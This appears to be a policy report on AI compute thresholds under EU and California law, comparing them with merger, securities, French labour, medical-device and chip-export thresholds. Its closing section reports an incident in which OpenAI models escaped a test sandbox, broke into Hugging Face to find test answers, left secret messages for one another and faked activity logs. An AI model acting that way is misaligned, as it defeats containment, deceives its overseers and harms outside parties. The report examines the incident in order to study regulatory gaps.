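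Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, does expect limits based on pre-training loss to redirect research. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and hold off crossing each one until they could understand and monitor their models better. In response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses the drawbacks of relying on loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that such a cap would push laboratories towards smaller base models with very intensive reinforcement learning. This is the mechanism the critics describe. But Kaplan's warning concerns a limit that stops a company from going further, whereas a reporting duty lets it continue.

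Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, because algorithms have improved so much. Developers would still want enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so a smaller final run doesn't mean a company has lost interest in compute.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, though no law required it to. 机器之心 reports that the company plans to spend the time on alignment research and on protecting its models' weights. The delay could explain any dip in Anthropic's training compute in early 2027.

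### How companies reacted to the European rules

Most leading Western developers agreed to follow the EU's Code of Practice rather than avoid it. Kroet (2025) reports that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. The European Commission also lists Anthropic as a signatory. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that a year later, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety and security work matched the Code.

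The number of signatures matters less than who signed, because many signatories may never train a model above the threshold. Twelve developers trained all 33 models on Epoch AI's 2025 list. Four of them (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral) signed the whole Code and trained 21 of the models. Six others, including NVIDIA, ByteDance and Huawei, don't appear on the Commission's list of signatories. Their absence may only mean that they prefer to show compliance another way or don't offer such models in Europe.

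Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security, which applies to models with systemic risk. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models of any size. In a statement quoted in Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*, xAI called other parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. xAI therefore accepted the only chapter that the compute threshold triggers. A company planning to stay below that threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have had no use for the chapter, so signing it suggests that xAI did not plan to do so.

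Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The refusal didn't exempt Meta from the Act. It was a dispute about how to comply, and Kaplan's statement didn't mention training smaller models. Refusing may have made compliance harder. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* notes that companies outside the Code lose the legal certainty it offers, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

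In July 2025, 44 chief executives of large European companies asked the Commission to postpone the rules for general-purpose models by two years, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. Their lobbying shows that they expected the rules to be costly or inconvenient, but it isn't a change in research. It may even have replaced one, since a company that expects to win a delay has no need to redesign its models.

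Some developers have also kept products out of Europe. Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it would not release its upcoming Llama models that handle both images and text in the EU, because regulation there was too unpredictable. The main problem was privacy law, which limits how Meta can train on Europeans' data. Meta still released Llama 3.1 405B in Europe, a text model that Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If Meta had been worried about the compute threshold, it would more likely have held back that model. In any case, Meta changed where it released its models, not how it trained them.

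### What outsiders would miss

The evidence is mostly about large companies, which have the least reason to avoid a light reporting duty. Startups without a safety team and developers whose training runs would fall just above a threshold have more reason to avoid it. But these companies attract less attention, and Epoch AI searched hardest among developers that already had enough hardware for large runs.

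A decision not to train a model usually leaves no public record. If a startup planned a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and settled for 9.5 × 10^24, outsiders would see only the model from the smaller run. The founders might say they cut the run to save money, which could be partly true. Critics of regulation have some incentive to publicise such a case, so it is mildly reassuring that Meta and xAI, which are both outspoken, haven't described one. But a small developer might prefer not to tell a regulator that it had planned its model around the law.

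Developers have also had little time to make deeper changes. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Developers had known about the duties for much longer, but they had not yet seen how strictly the office would enforce them. A laboratory that changed its research plans after receiving a request might not release the resulting model until 2027 or later.

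## What have thresholds done in other regulated fields?

Compute thresholds are too new to show how AI developers will behave in the long run, but companies in other industries have faced legal thresholds for decades. They often respond to a threshold, even when the only duty is to send the government a form. Usually they adjust the figure the regulator measures and leave the rest of the business alone. Innovation changed mainly where the duties were permanent and expensive, as they are for French employers, or where a regulator had to review a product before it went on sale, as with medical devices.

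| Field | What the rule brings | Can the government refuse? | What companies changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mergers | A filing and a wait of 10 to 30 days | Yes, it can challenge the deal | Deal prices, and which deals they attempted |
| US listed companies | More disclosure and an outside audit of internal controls | No | Their mix of debt and shares |
| French employers | A works council, a safety committee and other lasting duties | No | Number of staff; amount and kind of innovation |
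| US medical devices | Review before sale | Yes | Number and quality of new devices and patents |
| AI chips for China | A licence requirement | Yes | Chip designs |

### Merger filings

American merger law offers the strongest evidence that a filing requirement alone can have an effect. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large enough merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait before completing it. The Act didn't change which mergers are legal. The two agencies could already challenge a merger that would harm competition, but they often heard about it too late. Rivals used to merge quietly, hoping their operations would be too entangled to separate by the time anyone noticed.

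In 2001 an amendment raised the size at which companies had to report a deal from $10–15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) used this change as a natural experiment. With data on US mergers from 1994 to 2011, it compared the newly exempt deals with deals large enough to need a filing both before and after the change. Within each group, it also compared mergers between competitors, which the agencies are most likely to challenge, with all other mergers.

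Before the change, the agencies investigated about 160 of the smaller deals each year, compared with about 12 afterwards, according to Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018). Companies responded with about 324 more mergers between competitors each year than expected from the comparison groups. The result held when Wollmann excluded deals above $150 million and, separately, the software industry.

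The government charged $45,000 per filing, or 0.15% of the price of a $30 million deal. Lawyers cost extra, but the filing fee is a smaller share than the 0.42% of investment that The Future Society estimated for strict European rules at 10^25 FLOP. A duty can therefore change what companies do even if it costs a small fraction of a project.

Wollmann's yearly totals suggest that the fee and the paperwork weren't what put companies off. If they had been, small deals of every kind should have become more common once the filing was gone, but the number of newly exempt mergers fell by 25%, from an average of 2,128 a year before 2001 to 1,595 afterwards. Larger mergers, which still needed a filing, fell by 17% over the same period as the merger market cooled. Mergers between competitors, who had reason to fear an investigation, became more common relative to other small deals.

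Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger*, a later study of dialysis clinics, shows how much enforcement can depend on a filing. About 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and companies had to report only around half of them. When a reported purchase would have left a local market with very little competition, the FTC made the buyer give up the clinic in close to 90% of cases. It almost never did so after an unreported purchase, even one that created a local monopoly. Wollmann estimates that exemption from reporting cuts the chance of enforcement by about 90%, all else equal.

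Stapp (2019) objects in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* that Wollmann's 2019 study doesn't show harm to competition. That matters a great deal for merger policy but less for compute thresholds, where the question is whether a filing changes behaviour at all. Wollmann also counts two companies as competitors if they share an industry code, which is crude because even hospitals at opposite ends of the country share one.

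#### Deals just below the line

Wollmann studied which deals companies attempted. Other researchers have studied whether companies slightly reduce the price of a deal to avoid filing. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more mergers than expected just below the reporting threshold.

They described their checks in a post for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021) summarising an earlier draft, which used deals from 2001 to 2019. The threshold rises most years, and the cluster of deals moved with it. They found no cluster among hotel and real estate deals, which are exempt from filing. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits both facts. A master's thesis summarised by Financial Forum found the same cluster in nearly 10,000 deals from 2004 to 2023.

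A buyer can lower the official price of a company without leaving its owners much worse off. According to Kepler and colleagues, deals just below the filing threshold more often included earnouts, which are later payments that depend on how the business performs. Buyers were also more likely to keep the target's chief executive and to accept more of the risk that the seller had broken its promises. These deals were more often between direct competitors, especially in the same state and in industries with few companies, which is consistent with the other line of research on who avoids the filing.

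Wollmann had decided against looking for a cluster of deals at $50 million, partly because people like round numbers. In the data, 293 deals were worth exactly $50 million, while no nearby $100,000 band held more than 10. The Act also forbids companies to manipulate a deal's value to avoid filing, though Kepler and colleagues' results suggest that many do it anyway. Since 2005 the threshold has risen with national income, so it is rarely a round number and avoidance is easier to spot. Researchers looking for clusters in training compute would have the same problem as Wollmann, because 10^25 and 10^26 are both round numbers.

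#### Less publicity and narrow definitions

Companies also publicized deals less when they no longer had to report them. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), Wollmann examined more than 123,000 mergers and found that about 60% had no published price. After 2001, mergers without a published price grew by nearly 50% relative to the others. Lawyers had been warning clients that announcing a deal could alert authorities who would otherwise miss it.

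An AI developer just below a compute threshold might likewise publish less about its training, which would make avoidance even harder to detect. But most leading developers stopped publishing training figures for competitive reasons before any threshold applied, so publishing less would be weak evidence of avoidance.

What counts towards a threshold can matter as much as its level. The merger filing rules mostly exclude patents, trade secrets and other intellectual property that doesn't appear on a company's balance sheet. In 2022 a company that owned little else could sell for up to $404 million without a filing, four times the usual limit of $101 million. *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital* (2024) estimates that companies would have to report roughly 263 more deals a year if such assets counted. Distillation may create a similar gap in the American state AI laws.

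#### Would AI developers react the same way?

A developer can trim a training run by a few per cent about as easily as a buyer can lower a price slightly, so some runs may well bunch just below the compute thresholds. The larger response to merger thresholds, in which companies attempted deals they would otherwise have dropped, depended on the agencies' power to challenge a merger. California's AI law gives the state no comparable power over a model's release.

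Europe is closer to the merger case, because a provider that notifies the Commission is notifying an authority that can now restrict its model's access to the market. If AI developers behave like merging companies, those that expect an evaluation to go badly will be the most tempted to stay below 10^25 FLOP, while those that merely dislike paperwork will mostly notify the Commission.

Staying below the threshold also hides less in AI than it does in mergers. One dialysis clinic's purchase of another can go unnoticed for years, but a widely used AI model can't. A developer could hide the size of its training run but not the abilities of a model it sells to the public, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it seems dangerous enough.

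Reporting rules can also affect innovation indirectly. Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, found that unreported mergers led to less research spending and fewer patents than reported ones, at the merged companies and their competitors. They chose publicly traded targets, for which companies are unlikely to have manipulated the deal price. Competition also fell, so the most likely explanation is that the merged companies had less need to innovate. Critics of compute thresholds have a different effect in mind, that companies will redirect research to avoid reporting, which no company in this study did.

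### Disclosure by listed companies

Some American securities rules resemble California's AI law more closely. They require companies that cross a threshold to disclose information and strengthen internal controls, but companies don't need permission to cross it.

Several of these rules depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares held by people outside the company. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, studied three such thresholds with data on US listed companies from 1994 to 2018. They found that companies clustered below each threshold only in years when its rule applied, and didn't cluster at other values the researchers picked as a check.

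Ewens and colleagues then considered a company that would do equally well by staying below the threshold or crossing it. They estimated how large that company would have been if it had not tried to avoid the threshold, and inferred the cost of the duties from the cost of staying below.

| Threshold | What begins there | Size at which avoidance stops paying | Multiple of threshold | Implied yearly cost |
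|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | Fuller disclosure | $27 million | 1.1 | $26,000 |
| $75 million | Outside audit of internal controls, faster reports | $95 million | 1.3 | $122,000 |
| $700 million | End of several exemptions for newly listed companies | $838 million | 1.2 | $713,000 |

These multiples are close to the 1.1 to 1.4 that the notch model gave for a $1 million duty on AI developers. The match is partly luck, because the costs and industries are so different. But the securities data support the model's basic prediction that a modest duty holds back companies slightly above the threshold and hardly any others.

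Companies that stayed below a threshold did so by paying out more money to shareholders, which lowers the value of the shares, and borrowing to replace it. At the $75 million threshold, a company only just willing to do this raised debt's share of its total financing by about 11 percentage points. Companies just below a threshold also released more bad news in the quarter when the float is measured. Ewens and colleagues found no clear change in investment, even when they included research spending, which suggests that companies changed their reported size but not their research.

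One very light duty had no visible effect. From 2007, a company that crossed $700 million had 15 fewer days to file its reports, and companies didn't cluster below that line. They began clustering there only after 2012, when newly listed companies above the line also lost exemptions from audits and disclosure rules. The notification duties in AI law, without the testing and documents that accompany them in Europe, are probably closer to the shorter filing deadline than to the lost exemptions.

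Avoidance was also usually temporary, with most companies staying below a threshold for only a few years. As Ewens told Columbia Business School, "You're going to cross that threshold eventually." AI developers' plans grow much faster than most listed companies do, so developers would probably stop avoiding a threshold sooner.

#### How large are the costs?

Researchers disagree about how burdensome the securities rules are. In the published version of their study, Ewens and colleagues (2024) put the cost of the three sets of rules at 1.2% to 1.8% of market value for companies near the thresholds. For the median listed company, they estimate 4.3% in total, with a range of 2.1% to 6.3% under different assumptions. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation* also looks for clustering at $75 million, finds a modest amount from 2003 to 2009 and almost none from 2010 to 2015, and concludes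 that claims of a heavy burden are doubtful.

In both studies, clustering below a line depends on how burdensome the duty is and how easily companies can stay under the line. *The Costs of Firm Growth* makes the same point, that more clustering indicates a heavier burden only if the cost of adjusting stays fixed. If dozens of AI models turned up at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the reason might only be that developers lose almost nothing by cutting the last 1% of a run, though critics would probably call it proof that the European duties are crushing.

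Companies tend to report higher compliance costs than their behaviour implies. Those with a float between $75 million and $250 million reported a median cost of $510,000 for the internal-control rules, about four times the $122,000 that Ewens and colleagues inferred. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the lower one subtracts any benefit a company gets from complying, such as cheaper borrowing. Ewens and colleagues also warn that companies may exaggerate costs in surveys to win relief. That is a reason to be careful with industry claims about AI reporting costs, such as CCIA's complaint about the Commerce Department's figure of 333 hours.

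Rules like these might still affect whether companies list on the stock market at all. Ewens and colleagues examined 21,066 companies backed by venture capital. Without any of the estimated costs, the average yearly chance of going public after 2000 would have been 1.4% instead of 0.95%. That increase would reverse only about 7% of the fall since the 1990s. Similarly, AI reporting duties might deter a startup from ever trying to build a frontier model, and a search for bunching would miss this effect.

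The securities evidence is the best guide to what light disclosure duties will do in AI, but avoidance is harder to reverse in AI. A company can change its debt every year and undo the decision later, while a developer that trims a training run has a slightly weaker model for as long as it sells that model. This should make AI developers somewhat less willing to stay below a threshold to avoid reporting, except when the cut is tiny.

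### The French 50-employee line

French labour law imposes lasting and costly duties on companies with 50 or more employees. Such a company must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative, among other things. It doesn't need permission to hire its fiftieth worker, so it doesn't risk refusal. But for a company that wants to grow, staying at 49 employees is much more expensive than swapping shares for debt.

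Many French companies stay just below the size at which extra duties apply. Using data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, estimate that the duties cost companies the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They put the total loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP if wages are as rigid as they are in France, or 1.3% if wages can fall freely. These figures come from fitting an economic model to the sizes of companies, so they depend on the model as well as the data.

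That study treated technology as given. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, asked whether the same threshold affects innovation, which they measured with patents. They first compared companies of different sizes and found that the share with new patents drops sharply just below 50 employees. An earlier draft used a sample of more than 150,000 firms between 1994 and 2007, according to ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank.

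Companies of different sizes differ in many ways, so Aghion and colleagues added a stronger test. They looked at how companies responded to growing demand in the foreign markets they already exported to, since that demand is mostly outside a company's control. Companies usually innovate more when it grows, but those just below 50 employees responded much less, apparently because growing would have pushed them over the threshold.

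Aghion and colleagues estimate that the duties act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from companies above a certain size, which expect the duties to reduce what they gain from growing further. The estimates leave out benefits such as job security, as Aghion and colleagues acknowledge in their VoxEU article *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations*.

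#### A change in the kind of research

The French duties affected what companies invented as well as how much. Aghion and colleagues found that incremental patents declined but radical ones, identified by later citations or by how unusual their text was, did not. Their explanation is that a company willing to cross the threshold wants to grow far beyond it, so a small improvement isn't worth the trouble. Patents also shifted towards labour-saving automation.

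The shift towards automation is the closest parallel in these fields to what critics of compute thresholds predict. The law attached duties to the number of workers, and companies devoted more of their research to reducing the number they needed. Duties attached to compute could similarly push research towards methods that use less of it.

The fall in total innovation probably doesn't carry over to compute thresholds. A French company that invents something useful hires more people and becomes subject to the duties, so the law penalises success. An AI laboratory that finds a more efficient method can build the same model with less compute, further below the threshold. A compute threshold might therefore distort which research a laboratory chooses without discouraging research in general.

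The size of the burden also differs. If a developer spent €1.4 million a year on compliance, The Future Society's figure for 10^26 FLOP, the expense would equal a 2.6% tax on an annual profit of about €54 million. Any company with larger profits would bear a smaller burden, relative to its profit, than French employers do. The comparison is rough, since many AI developers make no profit, but it suggests that the French results apply mainly to small companies near the European threshold.

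A threshold's effect also depends on enforcement. Thresholds like the French one often have no visible effect on company sizes in the other countries that use them. Aghion and colleagues think the effect is clearer in France because many officials and strong unions make sure companies comply. Developers will likewise take the European threshold more seriously if the EU's AI Office earns a reputation for strictness.

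### Medical devices and prior approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required prior approval for some medical devices for decades. It sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class III devices generally need approval based on evidence of safety and effectiveness. Most Class II devices go through a lighter review, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most Class I devices need no review before sale.

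A device's class doesn't depend on a numerical threshold, so a company can't avoid a review by lowering a number. From the start, it has to design a different product or make its product more like an older one.

The FDA sometimes moves a type of medical device to a lower regulatory class. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) used FDA records, patents and insurance claims to compare types of device that the FDA moved with types that it didn't. After a move, companies produced more new technologies and better ones, with the largest gains among smaller, less experienced companies. More companies entered the market, and the prices of medical procedures fell. Severe injuries and other serious harms didn't increase, and they declined for mature technologies and where companies faced more liability.

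Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier draft, reports that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II added about 15 patents a year to a base of 8, and 2.3 new devices a year to a base of 0.5. Moving one from Class II to Class I added about 7 patents a year to a base of 19, though this result is less certain. Patents nearly tripled when companies no longer needed full approval, but rose by only about a third when the FDA removed the lighter review. The devices in the two groups differ, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two kinds of review. Some of the figures may also have changed in later drafts.

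Part of the burden is delay. Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School studied 30 years of FDA data, according to the Smith School of Business article *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. The first device of a new kind spent about 34% longer in approval than the next company's version. Stern valued the lost time at 7% of the product's expected lifetime revenue, and found that small companies were less likely to go first. A reviewer's unfamiliarity with a new product can therefore cost a company far more than the application.

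The lighter review creates a different incentive, because a company has less to prove if its product resembles an approved one. Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022), a blog post on an earlier version of Rogers's work, argues that device makers often avoid the latest technology because it would make equivalence harder to show. The post is commentary and does not measure this effect.

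These studies are good evidence that prior approval can change research, which matters for proposals to license AI models, but they are poor evidence about the notification-level duties in American AI law, which can't stop a release. They also concern well-established devices, and the FDA presumably moved the ones it had come to trust to lighter review. In slides for a talk at the FTC, Rogers calls review before sale compelling for high-risk, radical technologies. A new frontier model is arguably closer to that description than an X-ray machine is, so Rogers's finding that lighter review did no harm may not hold for AI.

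### Chips designed for China

The quickest response came from NVIDIA, which stood to lose a market. In August 2022 the US government told the company that it would need a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. NVIDIA warned investors that about $400 million of sales in that quarter were at risk. On 7 October the Commerce Department published a general rule covering chips that were very fast at calculating and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

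By early November, about ten weeks after the government's letter, NVIDIA was offering Chinese customers the A800 chip. It calculated as fast as the restricted A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The rule applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both calculation speed and data exchange, and NVIDIA had reduced the data rate because that hurt its customers less. It later did much the same with the H800, a version of its newer H100.

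The Commerce Department took about a year to close the gap. In October 2023 it dropped the test based on data exchange, so the A800 and H800 needed licences as well. NVIDIA then designed the H20, which calculated far more slowly than the H100 and fell within the new limits. In April 2025 the government required a licence for that chip too, and NVIDIA recorded a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell.

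NVIDIA changed its products because a refused licence would have cost it sales worth hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter. A €1 million compliance bill gives an AI developer a far weaker motive. The episode still shows that a company can design around a technical definition within weeks when enough money is at stake, and that the government may then change the definition.

The speed of NVIDIA's response is a weaker guide to how quickly AI research would respond. Slowing a connection on an existing chip is a small engineering job, and NVIDIA could sell the result at once. Moving a laboratory's staff and computing time from large training runs to distillation takes much longer.

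## Is the threshold a filter or a barrier?

No compute threshold now in force is a barrier, because developers remain free to train and release models above it. The EU's threshold works much like an initial filter, since it selects models for evaluation and the Commission can reconsider the selection. In California and New York, developers that cross the threshold must disclose more, but the state does not routinely examine their models. Either kind of threshold can deter a developer that fears the consequences of crossing it, and can miss a dangerous model even if nobody designed the model to avoid it.

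### The case for a filter

Heim and Koessler begin with a trade-off between how easy a measure is to apply and how well it tracks danger. Test results and user numbers are better indicators of some risks than compute is, but they come too late to guide precautions during training. A developer can estimate compute early enough to protect the weights from theft while the model is still training.

Compute also correlates with capability, but its link to risk is much weaker. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a lower loss tends to make the model more capable, and a more capable model tends to be more dangerous, but each of these links is loose. If, for illustration, the correlation at each link were 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.5. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse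 it and how well society can defend itself.

Heim and Koessler therefore argue that a crude measure should trigger light, provisional duties, while burdensome or final ones should depend on a measure that tracks risk better. So developers above the compute threshold should have to notify a regulator and evaluate their models, and the results should determine which safeguards the models need. A few precautions could start at the compute threshold, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

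They also think most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute. A biased hiring tool does harm because of how an employer uses it, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one. Their examples of filters in other fields include the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create.

The Institute for Law & AI defends thresholds on similar grounds. In comments on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state's governor, it argues that governments set cutoffs on continuous quantities in every other field and that doing so keeps a policy narrow. It concedes that models don't suddenly change in kind at some "talismanic number", and warns that fixed numbers go out of date.

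Without a filter, regulators would have to test far more models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047, argues that this would ruin many startups. By The Future Society's figures, internally evaluating 1,000 models at the 10^24 FLOP price of €362,500 each would cost about €363 million. Evaluating only 30 large models selected by a filter, at €644,000 each, would cost about €19 million.

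The study by Erben and colleagues for the EU's Joint Research Centre supports using the threshold as a filter, but it also shows that compute is a poor guide to performance on any one task. This is a weakness because a catastrophe might depend on one ability, such as finding flaws in software. A regulator can reasonably use compute to decide which models to test for that ability, but can't tell from compute which of them have it.

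### What makes a filter real in law

The threshold is a filter only if a second stage can overrule it. Developers need a way to show that a model above the threshold is harmless, their duties need to depend on evaluation results, and someone needs the power to change the threshold.

In the EU, a provider can contest its classification, companies that signed the Code of Practice must add safeguards when they find too much risk, and the Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold without a new Act. The weak point is that evaluation and security duties begin at the threshold, before anyone has found a problem, so a provider whose model turns out to be harmless will already have paid for most of the work.

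California has much less of a second stage. A developer can't avoid the duties by arguing that its model is harmless, and the duties stay largely the same whatever its assessments find. Only the legislature can change the threshold. Under the law quoted in California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must take account of federal and international thresholds in its yearly advice and aim for definitions that are simple to apply. It must consider both which models count as frontier models and who counts as a "large" developer.

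*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, so the state can check their claims. The threshold mainly determines which companies must disclose. A developer wrongly caught by it loses some staff time, so the lack of an appeal matters little while the duties are this light. It would matter a good deal if legislators attached heavier duties to the same threshold.

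South Korea avoids part of this problem by making compute only one of several tests.

### Does a filter deter?

A developer deciding whether to cross a threshold will weigh everything that might follow, including the filing. Let f be the cost of the filing and other routine work, q the chance that a closer look leads to something expensive, such as a long delay, and B the cost of that outcome. Crossing the threshold then has an expected cost of

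f + qB

A developer below the threshold may not be safe from the same outcome. If its chance of facing it is r, staying below saves only

f + (q − r)B

Suppose the routine work costs $1 million, and the bad outcome has a 10% chance of happening and would cost $100 million. If models below the threshold are never examined, so that r is zero, staying below saves an expected $11 million. In the break-even model, where a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $14 million, the cost of the routine work alone would keep developers below the European threshold if they wanted up to 1.4 times that much compute. With the full $11 million saving, the multiple rises to 2.5.

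But if regulators also catch dangerous models below the threshold, and r is 8%, the saving falls to $3 million and the multiple to 1.7. The Commission's power to designate smaller models therefore makes avoidance less attractive, even if the Commission seldom uses it. If regulators judge models above and below the threshold by the same tests, a developer also gains little by trimming a training run to stay below it.

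The probability q differs between developers, who know more about it than the regulator does. With r at zero, a developer that puts q at 1% saves an expected $2 million by staying below the threshold (a multiple of 1.6), while one that puts it at 30% saves $31 million (a multiple of 3.8). The developers that a regulator would most like to examine are therefore the most likely to stay below the threshold, much as merger filings deter competitors more than other companies.

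Heim and Koessler reply that cutting compute to stay below the threshold also makes a model weaker and so less risky. This is a good answer for large cuts but less convincing for small ones, which barely weaken the model. Still, the law already leaves models just below the threshold unexamined, and a model cut back to that level is about as dangerous as they are.

Developers must also guess what the duties will be by the time they finish a model. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for independent testing throughout training and deployment, and for power to order a dangerous model shut down. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature from January to implement them, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford,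 2026). A company planning a model for 2028 could reasonably plan for heavier duties above California's threshold than SB 53 imposes today.

### Does it catch the right models?

Models that fall below a fixed compute threshold become more capable every year, even if no developer tries to stay under it. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes this objection to the 10^26 figure, using an estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, developers could match a 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP after about four and a half years. If efficiency improves threefold a year, they could do it in a little over two. The threshold would still catch a less capable model whose older design needed more compute. If Sam McCandlish is right about the compute used for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, the threshold already misses frontier models.

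In SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might later pose catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*). Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the law's compute threshold at the time.

Better algorithms may be a reason to lower the threshold, but there are also reasons to raise it. Heim and Koessler would raise it if tests showed that models just above it posed little risk, or if cheaper chips let many small companies train models above it. Erben and colleagues want a higher threshold in Europe, while Anthropic wants a lower one in the United States.

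Much of this disagreement comes from two different uses of a filter. A regulator that wants to find a dangerous ability when it first appears can keep raising the threshold to follow the largest training runs. A regulator worried about the ability spreading would need a lower threshold or a different test, because models trained with less compute will eventually acquire it too. Transformer recommends compute thresholds for the first task and leaves open what to use for the second.

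Efficient models can make the threshold unreliable even for its first use, finding new dangers. If the most capable model no longer comes from the largest training run, regulators relying on a threshold that tracks the largest runs will look for those dangers in the wrong models. Letting regulators examine a smaller model when its test results are alarming would help, but that again requires a second stage, which California lacks.

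### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face hack

The most prominent failure of SB 53 so far had little to do with compute. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and California decided that OpenAI didn't have to report it. The evidence suggests the cause was the law's definition of an incident, which mostly requires deaths, injuries or enormous damage.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safety filters and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment without general internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the service that fetched software for them. They used the flaw to move through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face to look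 for the answers to the test. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office explained that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That explanation concerns the kind of incident, not the size of the model, so "threshold" here does not seem to refer to 10^26 FLOP.

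The law's text supports this reading. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the hack with the four kinds of incident that California, New York and Illinois require developers to report. The three that require actual harm didn't apply, because the hack injured nobody and did limited damage. That left only the fourth, which covers models that deceive their developer.

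Arnold and Llerena thought one could argue that the models had used deception and that OpenAI hadn't designed the test to provoke it. The hardest condition to meet was a material increase in catastrophic risk. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

Later evidence strengthens the case for deception. Mission Local reports that METR, which examined the incident with Redwood Research, found that the models had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. METR and Redwood published their findings in late August, after Snow's testimony. A regulator who called the incident deception would still have to decide whether it materially increased catastrophic risk.

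KQED instead attributes the gap to an express exclusion in the law for the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a sandbox, not to provoke an escape or an attack on another company.

Lowering California's compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would not have changed Snow's answer, because the hack still wouldn't have been a critical safety incident. If the law's definition of harm had covered any serious break-in by a frontier model, OpenAI would have had to report the hack, provided that at least one of the models was above 10^26 FLOP.

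That condition leaves a little room for doubt. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and neither the state's explanation nor Arnold and Llerena's analysis gives their training compute. Some frontier models are now trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold could have been a second obstacle. But if officials had thought OpenAI's models fell below it, saying so would have been a simpler explanation.

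The state's proposed remedy also fits this explanation. The November recommendations in the Governor of California's announcement include wider incident reporting and don't identify the compute threshold as the problem. They also include mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, which could cover developers below the threshold, but that proposal addresses much more than the hack.

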